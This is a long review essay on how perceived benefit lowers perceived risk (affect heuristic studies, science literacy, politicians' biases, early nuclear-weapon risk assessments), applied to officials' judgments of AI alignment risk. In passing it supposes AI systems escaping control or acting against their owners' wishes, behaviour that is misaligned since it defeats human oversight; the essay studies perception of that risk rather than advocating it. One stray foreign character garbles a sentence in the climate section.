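People usually rate technologies and activities they consider more beneficial as less risky. They tend to rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, measured this relationship in two ways and found it robust. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, asked young Swedish adults to rate 64 activities and found a correlation of −0.85 between the activities' average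 risk and benefit ratings. When one group rated only risk and another only benefit, the correlation was −0.86, so the pattern doesn't come from people trying to make their two answers consistent.

Part of that correlation reflects real differences between the items, though. The list ran from cocaine, smoking and shoplifting to reading, resting and drinking water. When 41 students rated almost the same list, cocaine averaged 6.22 out of 7 for risk and 1.59 for benefit, while reading averaged 1.42 and 6.10. People could give those ratings without any bias. The two studies of 30 hazards, which did not include cocaine or shoplifting, found no significant correlation. Better evidence comes from changing what people believe about a technology's benefit and seeing whether their view of its risk changes.

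### Judging by a feeling

Alhakami and Slovic linked the inverse relationship to people's overall opinion of an activity. People who liked it tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. Finucane and colleagues proposed that both judgements come from an *affect heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people rely on their feeling that something is good or bad.

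Over a lifetime, people attach good and bad feelings to the images something brings to mind. For nuclear power, these images might be a mushroom cloud or a brightly lit city. People without accident statistics to hand judge how risky nuclear power is by their overall feeling about it. They judge its benefits by the same feeling, so if one judgement is favourable, the other probably will be too.

This account predicts a causal effect as well as a correlation. Someone who learns that a technology is more useful than they thought should like it more and therefore judge it less risky, even though they have learned nothing about its risks.

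Relying on feelings is often sensible. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment by the neurologist Antonio Damasio in which people gambled by drawing cards from four decks. Some decks offered large winnings but occasionally a catastrophic loss. Healthy players learned to avoid these decks. Patients with frontal lobe damage, who could still reason but showed no bodily sign of unease before drawing from a dangerous deck, kept drawing from it and lost a great deal of money. But the healthy players acquired their unease by losing, so feelings are a less reliable guide to a technology that has brought large benefits and has not yet had its worst accident. People judging it have only the benefits to go by.

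### Rating against the clock

Finucane and colleagues reasoned that time pressure should strengthen the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit, because people in a hurry have less chance to weigh evidence and rely more on their feelings. They had 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia rate 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, for risk and for benefit on 7-point scales. About half the students could take as long as they liked. The others saw a clock that ran out after 5.2 seconds. The computer then flashed a warning and beeped until they answered.

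The researchers then calculated the correlation between each student's risk and benefit ratings across 21 items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their scores were extreme. The correlation averaged −0.33 without time pressure and −0.45 with it. The difference was only borderline significant even on a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility that time pressure weakens the relationship. On a two-tailed test, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 11% if time pressure had no effect. The students without time pressure were also fairly quick, taking about 5.5 seconds per risk rating, compared with 4.4 seconds for those under time pressure.

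A second analysis is more useful for comparing one official with another. For each item, the researchers checked whether the students who thought it more beneficial also thought it less risky. Averaged over the 23 items, the correlation was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. For nuclear power plants, it was −0.30 and −0.07. Slovic and colleagues later wrote that the inverse relationship "increased greatly under time pressure", which is fair for this analysis but overstates the result of the first.

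Among students who took their time, how useful a student thought nuclear power was barely predicted how risky that student thought it was. Groups of fewer than 30 give only a rough estimate for any single item, and people who choose high numbers on every scale can hide some of a negative relationship. Still, the weak result is a reason not to assume that a minister who thinks unusually well of AI must also think it unusually safe. We don't know whether a busy minister is more like the hurried students or the unhurried ones.

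### A few sentences about nuclear power

In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues tested whether information about a technology's benefits changes how risky people judge it to be, and whether information about its risks changes how beneficial they judge it to be. They asked 219 students at the University of Oregon (the paper also gives the number as 213) to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. The students then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. One group read that the risks were high, another that the risks were low, a third that the benefits were high and a fourth that the benefits were low. Each text discussed only risks or only benefits.

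In the low-risk text on nuclear power, students read that the industry had a good safety record, that federal regulators worked at every plant, and that the most serious accident in US history, at Three Mile Island, had not harmed anyone's health. After they read it, their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits.

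The high-benefit text is closer to what an official hears about AI. In it, students read that nuclear power could supply almost unlimited electricity, end the country's dependence on distant oil producers and contribute greatly to its economic development. The text fairly describes a powerful technology with strategic value, and the affect heuristic predicts that reading it will make nuclear power seem safer.

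The averages don't show how often the texts failed. Each of 219 students read three texts, for a total of 657 attempts to change a rating. The targeted rating moved in the intended direction in 50% of attempts, stayed the same in 33% and moved the wrong way in 16%. When it moved as intended, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

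The predicted change was therefore about twice as common as its opposite, which is decent support for the theory. But both ratings moved as predicted in only about 23% of all attempts, so the affect heuristic describes a tendency in a group of students much better than it describes any individual student.

### The replication

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They used the original texts, registered their plans in advance and chose a statistical method that accounts for each person having rated three technologies. People rated risk and benefit from 1 to 10, and the table shows how much they changed their rating of whichever one their text didn't mention.

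| What people read | Rating the text left out | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The third row matters most for AI, because it shows that reading that a technology's benefits were high, with nothing about its risks, lowered its judged risk by 0.62 of a point. This figure may be slightly too high, because no group rated the technologies twice without reading about them in between, so a general drift in the ratings would look like an effect of the text. People who read that the benefits were low also lowered their risk ratings, by 0.14. If that drop was drift, the effect of the high-benefit text was 0.48.

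Half a point is a modest change, too small to make a frightened official complacent. But it came from reading a few sentences, and officials who deal with AI hear about its benefits all the time. The experiment can't show whether repetition would strengthen the effect or whether it would fade over time, because people gave their second ratings right after reading.

The low-benefit text made people think less of the technologies' benefits, but they didn't conclude that the technologies were more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may not stir much feeling, or that people know useless technologies are seldom very risky. There was a hint of this in the original experiment, where only two of the twelve average results went against the prediction, both from low-benefit texts.

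Warnings had the largest effect. People who read about high risks lowered their ratings of benefit by a full point. This supports the idea that officials who are told AI is dangerous may partly hear that it is less valuable than they think. Officials who are sure of AI's value may then dismiss the warning, though this is a guess.

### What a lower rating means

Finucane and colleagues acknowledged that people might reach these answers by calculation. Someone asked to rate the risk of nuclear power may report a *net judgement*, the risk left after allowing for the benefit. Reading about the benefits would then lower their rating without changing their beliefs about accidents.

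Two officials might both lower their rating of an AI system's risk from 5 to 4 after a briefing on its benefits, but for different reasons. One now thinks a failure is less likely, which is a mistake because the briefing contained no evidence of that. The other's estimate of the probability hasn't changed and may be sound, but the risk now seems more worth taking because the reward looks larger. In the hopeful argument, the first official's mistake is a problem for the fourth premise, a sound estimate, while the second official's greater willingness to accept risk is a problem, if at all, only for the fifth, adequate measures.

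The time-pressure experiment, the weaker of the two, is some evidence against net judgements, since weighing benefit against risk takes effort and hurrying should have made people do less of it. The experiment with the texts can't distinguish the two explanations, because a person who subtracts benefit from risk will also give a lower risk rating after reading about benefits. Researchers could distinguish them by asking for the probability of an accident or the number of deaths in a year instead of a rating.

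Another possible explanation is a *halo effect*, in which people who think well of something overall tend to think well of its particular qualities too, as when an employer assumes that a charming applicant is also punctual. Finucane and colleagues describe their result as similar to a halo effect. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't settle whether the good overall opinion is a feeling or a belief that people have reasons for.

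Trust might also explain part of the pattern. People who trust the companies and agencies behind a technology may believe their promises of both benefits and safety, which would make the two judgements go together in a survey. Trust can't easily explain the experiments, because the researchers assigned the texts at random, which should have spread the more trusting people evenly across the groups. Reading a text might have changed people's trust, though, since the low-risk text mentioned federal regulators at every plant. For AI, the link between trust and low judged risk may be weaker. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), which draws on a survey of 10,294 Chinese adults, presents the idea of "vigilant trust", in which people trust AI without becoming less aware of its risks.

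Neither Efendic and colleagues nor Finucane's team measured whether the texts changed people's feelings about the technologies. Their experiments therefore show that information about benefits can lead people to judge a technology less risky, but they don't show that feelings are the reason.

### Experts and careful thinkers

Slovic and colleagues describe a study of whether experts' likes and dislikes predict their judgments of risk. British toxicologists first gave a quick rating, from bad to good, to each of 30 chemical items such as benzene, aspirin and dioxin in food. They then judged the risk from a very small exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level at which a regulator would begin to be concerned. The risks at such doses should all have been low and similar, so the first ratings should have predicted little about the judgments of risk.

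Of the 97 toxicologists, 95 tended to see more risk in tiny exposures to the chemicals they rated as bad. The median correlation between favorable ratings and judged risk was −0.50. In an earlier study, the same toxicologists had rated the risks and benefits of various hazards. Those who had strongly tended to rate riskier hazards as less beneficial were also more likely to show a strong link between disliking a chemical and judging it risky. This suggests that some experts rely on their feelings more than others do.

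Some of the correlation between liking and judged risk may come from what toxicologists know. In their survey of the British Toxicology Society, Slovic and colleagues found that only 32.3% of members thought that cancer-causing chemicals that damage DNA have a dose below which they don't cause tumours. A toxicologist who doubts that any dose is safe has a scientific reason both to call such a chemical bad and to worry about a trace of it. That doubt may also be why 27.5% of members would not drink tap water that contained a carcinogen at a level too low to concern regulators.

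Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, surveyed 19 senior managers at a major British chemical company. The managers judged the risks of most chemicals to be quite small, lower than toxicologists did and far lower than the public did. As with the industry toxicologists, their work may have shaped this view, or they may have chosen the work because they already held it, and a survey of 19 people from one company can't show which.

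Financial analysts seem able to avoid this pattern when they know the particular stock. Slovic and colleagues describe a study by Yoav Ganzach in which analysts judged unfamiliar stocks and expected the ones they thought were good to have both high returns and low risk. With familiar stocks, they expected higher returns to come with higher risk. A new kind of AI system is more like an unfamiliar stock, even to someone who has followed technology for years.

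Skagerlund and colleagues gave 41 university students a three-question test of *cognitive reflection*, the ability to notice and reject a wrong answer that comes to mind first. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but it costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05. Students who did better on the test had a weaker inverse relationship between their risk and benefit ratings of the 64 activities, even after the researchers allowed for general intelligence (a correlation of 0.32).

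The study had 41 students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.6, and Skagerlund and colleagues urge caution. A weaker inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit also isn't necessarily more accurate, because many of the risky activities on the list really do have little benefit.

### One's own technology and a rival's

All these experiments concern benefit rather than power. Finucane's high-risk text on nuclear power warned that the waste contains plutonium, which can be turned into nuclear weapons. Both this warning and the promise of unlimited electricity describe what the technology can do, but the promise was meant to make students like nuclear power more and the warning to make them like it less. We therefore can't use the affect heuristic to predict how someone will judge a technology's risk from its power unless we know whether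 they welcome that power.

Whether people welcome a technology's strategic value depends largely on whose technology it is. A missile, for example, reassures the country that owns it and frightens its neighbour. If officials like their own country's technology and dislike a rival's, the affect heuristic predicts that they will judge their own to be low in risk and the rival's to be high, even if the two are identical. Greater belief in the technology's power might strengthen both feelings, so that an official who became more impressed by AI would worry less about their own country's systems and more about a rival's. This is an inference from experiments on ordinary consumer and energy technologies, and no study of officials has confirmed it.

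Some of the difference would be reasonable. A rival government is more likely than your own to use AI against you, so it makes sense to worry more about how its systems will be used. But alignment risk depends on how a system's makers built and tested it. An official who knows that two systems had the same design and tests has no good reason to think the foreign one is more likely to escape control. If the inference is right, liking the home system would lead officials to underestimate its alignment risk.

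A seminar abstract by Cheng (2026) summarises the closest thing to a direct test. In one experiment, participants evaluated the same AI model, with the same performance, but were told that it came from their own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. Cheng concludes that people judge AI by the geopolitical identity it represents as well as by its capabilities. In another experiment, messages that presented foreign technology as a threat to the nation lowered people's positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. Both results support the first step of the inference, that national rivalry affects how much people like an AI system. The second step, that liking a system makes people think it is less likely to fail, still needs to be tested.

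Research on nuclear weapons offers less direct evidence. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which the affect heuristic and other biases increased support for nuclear strikes. People opposed to nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected number of American troop deaths rose. People's opinions of their country's most destructive weapon can apparently depend on what it would do for their own side. But a person can support a strike and still think the weapons might go off by accident.

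Interviews with Chinese AI users suggest that the real pattern may be more complicated. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, a graduate student calls ChatGPT powerful but fears that her data might go straight to the US government, so she uses the Chinese system DeepSeek. This fits the inference. But when she wants to complain about her university, she trusts ChatGPT more because the Chinese government won't find out. She seems to consider who could hurt her in each case, rather than relying only on a general liking for Chinese technology.

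Both of her worries are about people who might misuse what she types. A proper test would also have to ask about failure. Researchers could give officials the same description of an AI system, including how its makers tested it, and tell half of them that it belongs to their own government and the other half that it belongs to a rival. The officials would then separately estimate how much the system can do, how likely its owner is to use it against them, and how likely the system is to act against its owner's wishes. If they gave a lower estimate on the last question when the system was their own government's, that would be good evidence that the affect heuristic influences judgments of alignment risk.

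## Whether knowledge, numeracy and high office improve judgement of risk

Most officials who might take part in such a test know little about how AI systems work, but a minister usually has a good general education, some skill with numbers and long experience of making decisions. If any of these improves judgement of risk, leaders might do better than the students and online volunteers in the experiments on the affect heuristic.

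### Knowing more science

According to the *knowledge-deficit model*, people resist new technologies because they don't understand them. Under this model, fear of nuclear power or genetic engineering comes largely from ignorance and superstition, and people who learned the science would come to agree with the experts. If the model is right, learning more should calm people about technologies that experts think are safe, and worry them about technologies that concern experts more than the public. The hopeful argument depends on something like the second prediction being true of leaders and AI.

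In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), Allum, Sturgis and colleagues tested whether people who know more science think better of it. They combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. Respondents answered factual questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and gave their opinions on statements such as "modern science does more harm than good". For each survey, the researchers calculated how strongly knowledge predicted a favourable attitude, after allowing for age, sex and education.

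The average effect was 0.08, so someone one standard deviation above average in knowledge was only 0.08 standard deviations above average in attitude. If both follow a bell curve, that person knows more than 84% of people but is more favourable than just 53%. The effect is tiny, but it remained when the researchers added 200 invented results of exactly zero, which lowered the average only to 0.05. A later study, *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024), found a positive correlation between knowledge and attitudes in all but one of 144 countries.

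The subject people know about also matters. General scientific knowledge predicted attitudes to science as a whole (0.14) but had almost no relation to attitudes to genetically modified food. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted attitudes to genetically modified food somewhat better (about 0.07, based on the coefficients Allum and colleagues report). A minister with a chemistry degree may therefore have little advantage in thinking about AI.

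These surveys mostly measured attitudes, and a favourable attitude may rest on a poor estimate of the risk. The questions on nuclear power are a partial exception because they covered how dangerous people thought nuclear power stations were. People who knew more science tended to be more favourable to nuclear power too. Allum and colleagues also cite British research from 1992 in which people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to be either strongly for or strongly against it, a split that an average would hide.

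### Climate change and nuclear power

Climate change is a good test of the deficit model's other prediction, since climate scientists have long been more worried than the public. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate from 0 to 10 how much risk climate change and nuclear power each pose to health, safety or prosperity. These ratings measure judged risk but don't separate probability from severity. The respondents also answered eight questions on basic science and 14 on numeracy, including the bat-and-ball puzzle, which 12% got right.

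People who did better on tests of science and numeracy were slightly less concerned about climate change, with correlations of −0.05 for science and −0.09 for numeracy. Their values mattered far more. Kahan and colleagues found that hierarchical individualists, who accept social rank and dislike government interference, rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, while egalitarian communitarians, who want more equality and more collective action, rated it at 7.4.

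The researchers checked whether this gap was smaller among people who were better at science and numbers. The table shows the ratings implied by the study's published coefficients for typical members of each group who scored one standard deviation below or above average on the tests.

| Hazard | Worldview | Low test score | High test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Egalitarian communitarian | 8.2 | 8.4 |
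| Climate change | Hierarchical individualist | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Nuclear power | Egalitarian communitarian | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Nuclear power | Hierarchical individualist | 6.2 | 4.0 |

For both hazards, the gap between the two groups is about a point wider among people with high scores, a扩 difference that Kahan and colleagues emphasise. On climate change, the groups' ratings move apart as scores rise, but on nuclear power, high scorers in both groups see less risk, and the gap widens only because one group's rating falls further. Test scores alone account for 9% of the variation in ratings of nuclear power, compared with 1% for climate change.

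People who were better at science and numbers worried less about nuclear power, whatever their politics. They may have been right to worry less, but the study can't show this because it didn't compare anyone's rating with an independent estimate of the risk. Still, it gives no support to the idea that a scientifically literate official will be more alert to the dangers of a powerful technology.

Educated people are also divided on issues other than climate change. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, used a large American survey from 2006 and 2010 to study six issues. On four of them (stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change), people with more education or scientific knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines. For example, the odds that a person accepted evolution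 fell with each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale, and fell by about a further quarter per step among people who had taken more science courses.

Education didn't widen the disagreement on nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Both were controversial, but neither had become part of the conflict between America's political and religious camps. This suggests that education widens disagreement mainly after the camps have taken sides. The climate result is the least reliable of the six because its main analysis had only 141 people. The outcomes also differed between topics, as people weighed the risks of nanotechnology against its benefits but said whether they would eat genetically modified food.

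### Explanations for the wider gap

Kahan and colleagues explain the pattern as *motivated reasoning*, in which people interpret evidence to favour the conclusion they want. An ordinary person's opinion of climate change barely affects the climate, but it can greatly affect their friendships. At an oil refinery in Oklahoma City, for example, colleagues might avoid someone who worries about climate change. People may therefore benefit from believing what their friends believe, and those who are good with evidence are better at finding support for that belief and explaining away evidence against it. Kahan and colleagues call this their best provisional understanding and say it needs experimental testing.

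Drummond and Fischhoff give a good reason to doubt that skill at defending a position explains the widening of disagreement. Earlier studies had found the same widening among people who merely *thought* they knew a lot about science, and who may not have had that skill. They may be more confident, and so give more extreme answers. If education raises confidence faster than it raises knowledge, educated people will disagree more sharply even if none of them distorts the evidence.

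Educated people may also know more about what their own side thinks. A conservative who follows politics closely knows the conservative position on climate change, while one who doesn't may give an answer near the middle. The wording of the climate question could also contribute. In Drummond and Fischhoff's data, respondents were told to assume that climate change was happening and asked how much it would bother them. Those who rejected the assumption might have answered in protest, and better-educated people might have been quicker to notice the assumption.

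Differences in trust could also explain the disagreement, without any bias. Two people who trust different newspapers will learn different things, and the more they read, the more their views may differ. Surveys taken at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations, or even show that education causes the disagreement.

The explanations have different implications for leaders. Kahan's explanation depends on ordinary people having so little influence that their mistaken beliefs about the climate do them no harm. A president's beliefs can change what happens, which gives a president a stronger reason to get them right. But a president also has more to lose by contradicting supporters, so the social pressure to agree with them may be stronger too. If the problem is overconfidence, high office probably doesn't help, since few people around a president have much to gain from pointing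 out what the president doesn't know.

### Feeling informed

In a representative sample of 501 American adults, people who were more opposed to genetically modified food and more concerned about it knew less science but thought they understood such food better. Each extra point of opposition, on a scale from 1 to 7, was associated with a score 1.35 points lower on a science quiz that ran from −45 to 45, and with a self-rated understanding 0.26 points higher, also out of 7. The result was similar when only the genetics questions were counted.

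The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. In another survey, strong opponents in the United States, France and Germany all rated their own knowledge higher than other respondents rated theirs, but they scored significantly lower on the test only in the United States. For climate change, neither actual nor claimed knowledge was significantly related to how far people departed from the scientific consensus.

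The comparison between the two kinds of knowledge is imperfect, because the quiz asked about things like the size of electrons, while people rated how well they understood genetically modified food. A campaigner who has spent years reading about seed patents and herbicides could do badly on the quiz and still be right to claim a good understanding of the subject. But most participants in a follow-up gave food safety or health as the main reason for their opposition, and some knowledge of genetics helps in judging those risks.

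People with almost no opposition to genetically modified food also rated their understanding a little higher than people with mild opposition did. Having any firm opinion may make people feel informed. If so, a minister who is sure that AI is safe and one who is sure that it is deadly may both overestimate how much they know.

### Knowing how AI works

For a more direct test, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, gave people multiple-choice questions about AI itself and measured how willing they were to use it. People who scored lower tended to be more willing. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 senior executives the researchers surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

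On most measures, people who knew less about AI were keener on it. Students who scored lower on knowledge of AI were more willing to have a chatbot help with their essays, and lower-scoring members of an online panel reported using AI more often. Tully and colleagues' explanation is that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it can do something like write a love poem. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as humour or empathy, people who knew more about AI were more willing to let it do the work.

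Willingness to use AI is a poor guide to how risky a person thinks it is. One of the studies measured views of AI's power and risks more directly. It asked 1,000 online participants how capable AI was of seven tasks, including composing a song and piloting a plane, and how far they shared four fears, including that AI would turn against humans. Participants who knew more about AI thought it more capable and feared it less.

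This is weaker evidence against the hopeful argument than it first appears. The people who best understood AI tended to think it more capable and fear it less, but both relationships were weak. The published statistics imply correlations with AI knowledge of about 0.15 for capability and −0.11 for fear. With correlations that low, the participants who thought AI most capable could have been either more or less afraid of it than the others, and Tully and colleagues' main results don't include that comparison. Three of the four fears were also not directly about loss of control, but about people losing their humanity, becoming obsolete or losing the ability to connect with each other.

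The results also complicate the affect heuristic, in which a single good or bad feeling governs how people judge both benefits and risks. People who knew less about AI were more favourable to it, on a measure that included whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. They also feared it more, whereas the heuristic implies they should have feared it less. Awe may be the reason, since people can feel it towards something that frightens them.

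### Politicians and citizens

Politicians might still judge risk better than other people with the same knowledge, because they make difficult decisions for a living and have come through a demanding selection process. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with people who weren't politicians. Both groups did experimental tasks that tested for *choice anomalies*, which are predictable inconsistencies in how people decide. One example is spending more on a failing project because of what it has already cost. Another is choosing differently when the same gamble is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved.

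The politicians were at least as prone to these anomalies as other people. Experience in office doesn't seem to have corrected these errors. This may be because politicians often leave office before anyone can tell whether their decisions were good, so they get little of the feedback that expertise depends on.

Other research is more divided. *In a league of their own*, a chapter that compares Dutch local politicians with students, sorts earlier studies into those that found no gap between politicians and other people, those that found mostly differences, and those in between. It puts Sheffer and colleagues in the first group, although Sheffer's own summary is less favourable to politicians. Choice tasks also don't test whether people can estimate the risks of AI. A person can be perfectly consistent about gambles with known odds and still have no idea how likely an AI system is to escape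 control.

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer sought a more general answer by pooling experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. In a typical experiment, half of each group reads one version of a question and half reads another. Suppose mentioning a rival's lead raises support for a national AI programme by 10 percentage points among citizens and by 14 among officials. The analysis tests whether a difference as large as those 4 points could easily be due to chance.

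Kertzer made 162 comparisons of this sort. With so many, about eight would look significant at the usual 5% level even if officials and citizens always responded identically, so Kertzer used a stricter method that limits the share of false alarms. Only 19 (11.7%) remained significant. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that this result holds up in many robustness tests.

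Officials and citizens may also have differed in some of the other 143 comparisons. Officials are hard to recruit, and small samples can miss real differences. In a hypothetical experiment with 200 officials and 2,000 citizens, if a change of wording really moved the officials 0.2 standard deviations further than the citizens, an ordinary significance test would detect the difference only about 27% of the time, and a stricter test would do so less often. Kertzer's result is good evidence against a large and general gap, but it is compatible with many modest ones.

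The experiments also compare how much people change their answers, which doesn't show how accurate those answers are. An official might start with a well-informed estimate that an accident has a 2% chance, while a citizen starts at 20%. If the same misleading article halves both estimates, both people have changed their answers by the same proportion, but one may still be much closer to the truth.

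Kertzer's work makes the experiments on ordinary people more relevant to leaders. If reading about a technology's benefits makes ordinary people rate it as less risky, it is more reasonable to expect a similar effect on ministers than to assume, without evidence, that they are unaffected.

Where elites and the public differ in their political attitudes, Kertzer attributes many of the gaps to the demographic makeup of elites rather than to their expertise. After he controlled for demographic characteristics, the two groups held similar views on foreign policy. *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), a Marginal Revolution blog post that welcomes Kertzer's paper, says more bluntly that elites argue from their class and demographic biases. Demographics could also explain differences in how elites and the public judge risk. Men tend to rate most hazards lower than women do, so a cabinet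 made up mostly of men might worry less about AI than the public does, even if its members had learned nothing that made AI seem safer.

Politicians in these experiments had to answer without their staff. In office, a minister can ask for a briefing, send it back with questions and get a second opinion from another department. This gives ministers an advantage over ordinary citizens, possibly a bigger one than any difference in how they reason, but only for risks they think to ask about.

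## What the makers and owners of nuclear weapons understood of their risks

The people who built and owned the first nuclear weapons were among the best-briefed officials on any technology, and they understood early how powerful the bomb would be. Their record therefore shows which risks people with that understanding notice, how soon they notice them, and what gets them to act. Some of the risks appear in the earliest documents, but others went unnoticed for decades or stayed out of official plans long after someone had noticed them.

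### Fallout

In March 1940, Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists in England, explained how to make a bomb from uranium-235, the rare light form of uranium. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they estimated that the explosion would release about as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite, enough to destroy life in the centre of a big city. They also warned that wind would spread radioactive material, which might kill people several miles downwind.

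This is one of the best examples for the hopeful argument that people who understand a technology's power will also understand its risks. The physicists recognized the danger of radiation, one of the weapon's worst side effects, at the same time as they recognized its power. They asked for squads with measuring instruments to keep people out of contaminated areas, and for research on how much radiation a person could safely receive. They also doubted that Britain could use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable as a British weapon.

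They still urged Britain to start production as soon as possible, mainly because they feared the weapon. Germany might be building the same bomb, no shelter would protect a city against it, and the best reply they could think of was to threaten to use one in return.

Frisch and Peierls foresaw the danger of fallout without an accurate idea of the bomb's power. They thought about a pound of uranium-235 would be enough for an explosion. In 1943, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, estimated 15 kilograms, more than thirty times as much. Frisch and Peierls also estimated that the bomb would be as powerful as 1,000 tons of explosive. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* calls this very conservative, and the Hiroshima bomb was about fifteen times as powerful.

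Fallout is a risk from use when it lands on an enemy and a risk from failure when it lands on people the user meant to spare. American scientists continued to study both the local and the global danger. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, Reines (1947) estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the whole planet's air. This research did not prevent the worst fallout accident in American history, which happened in 1954.

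### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer studied whether an atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, could set off a far larger explosion by fusing light ones. This was the idea behind the hydrogen bomb. One of the group, Edward Teller, noticed that the heat might also fuse nuclei in the air or the sea, and that the reaction might then spread around the world. If it did, a single test could accidentally kill everyone.

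Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, quotes Compton's recollection that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Compton took the question seriously enough to use it as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb's designers their own place to work.

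The physicists checked the danger by comparing two rates. Fusion heats the air, and hot air loses energy, mostly because its electrons give off radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. What matters is the ratio between the two:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained from fusion

If the factor is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it and the reaction dies out.

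They then chose assumptions that made the danger look as large as possible. They considered nitrogen, the most worrying of the common gases in air, and assumed its nuclei fused as readily as theory allowed and always by the reaction that released the most energy. Even at about 35 billion degrees, roughly a hundred times the temperature at which they expected a hydrogen bomb's fuel to ignite, the safety factor was 60.

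When the physicists wrote up the argument in 1946, they were a little less comfortable. The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees, although no bomb then being considered could heat enough air to that point. They also identified an extra safeguard, which is that light in a large mass of hot air bounces off the electrons and carries away more energy. They admitted that the air might burn in some less simple way, and said that more work was highly desirable.

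Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists knew by July 1945 that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, and Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would before the first atomic test. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited. Later that year, Teller told Fermi that the risk of ignition had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to say so.

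In 1979, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory confirmed that neither the air nor the oceans can sustain a runaway fusion reaction. Igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

Ord is less satisfied with how the wartime scientists reached their answer. Secrecy kept anyone outside the project from reviewing the calculation, and the people who made it wanted their country to have the bomb. He also points out that Los Alamos later spent much longer calculating the power of a hydrogen bomb and still got it badly wrong, which makes it hard to believe that the chance of error in 1942 was below 1%.

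This criticism is partly right. Pessimistic assumptions protect a calculation against a wrong number, but not against a process that nobody has thought of, and an overlooked process caused the later mistake. That mistake, however, made the bomb about two and a half times as powerful as predicted. The wartime calculation would have had to be wrong by a factor of at least sixty to matter, even at a temperature far above what the bomb could reach.

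In this case, the hopeful argument held as far as its fourth premise. Knowing how hot the bomb would be led Teller to ask whether it could cause a disaster, and his question led to a sound estimate. But the physicists had an advantage that nobody has with alignment risk. Their calculation depended mostly on the repulsion between nuclei, which was among the best-understood things in physics.

German leaders faced a similar question. According to the armaments minister Albert Speer, whose account Ord quotes, the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain that a chain reaction would stay under control. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the earth turning into a star, but also joked about it. Speer's account does not mention him ordering a calculation.

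### The arms race

Harry Truman had been president for less than two weeks when Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, briefed him on both the power and the danger of the bomb in April 1945. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) told him that a weapon able to destroy a city would probably be ready within four months, and that the United States could not keep its monopoly. He warned that a small nation, or even a group, might one day build such a weapon in secret and use it without warning, and that civilisation might be completely destroyed.

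Two days earlier, Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, had written that if the United States continued to lead in atomic weapons, its future would be "much safer" and the chances of world peace much better (Groves, 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). Groves knew more about the bomb than Stimson did, but Stimson saw how soon its strategic value would run out.

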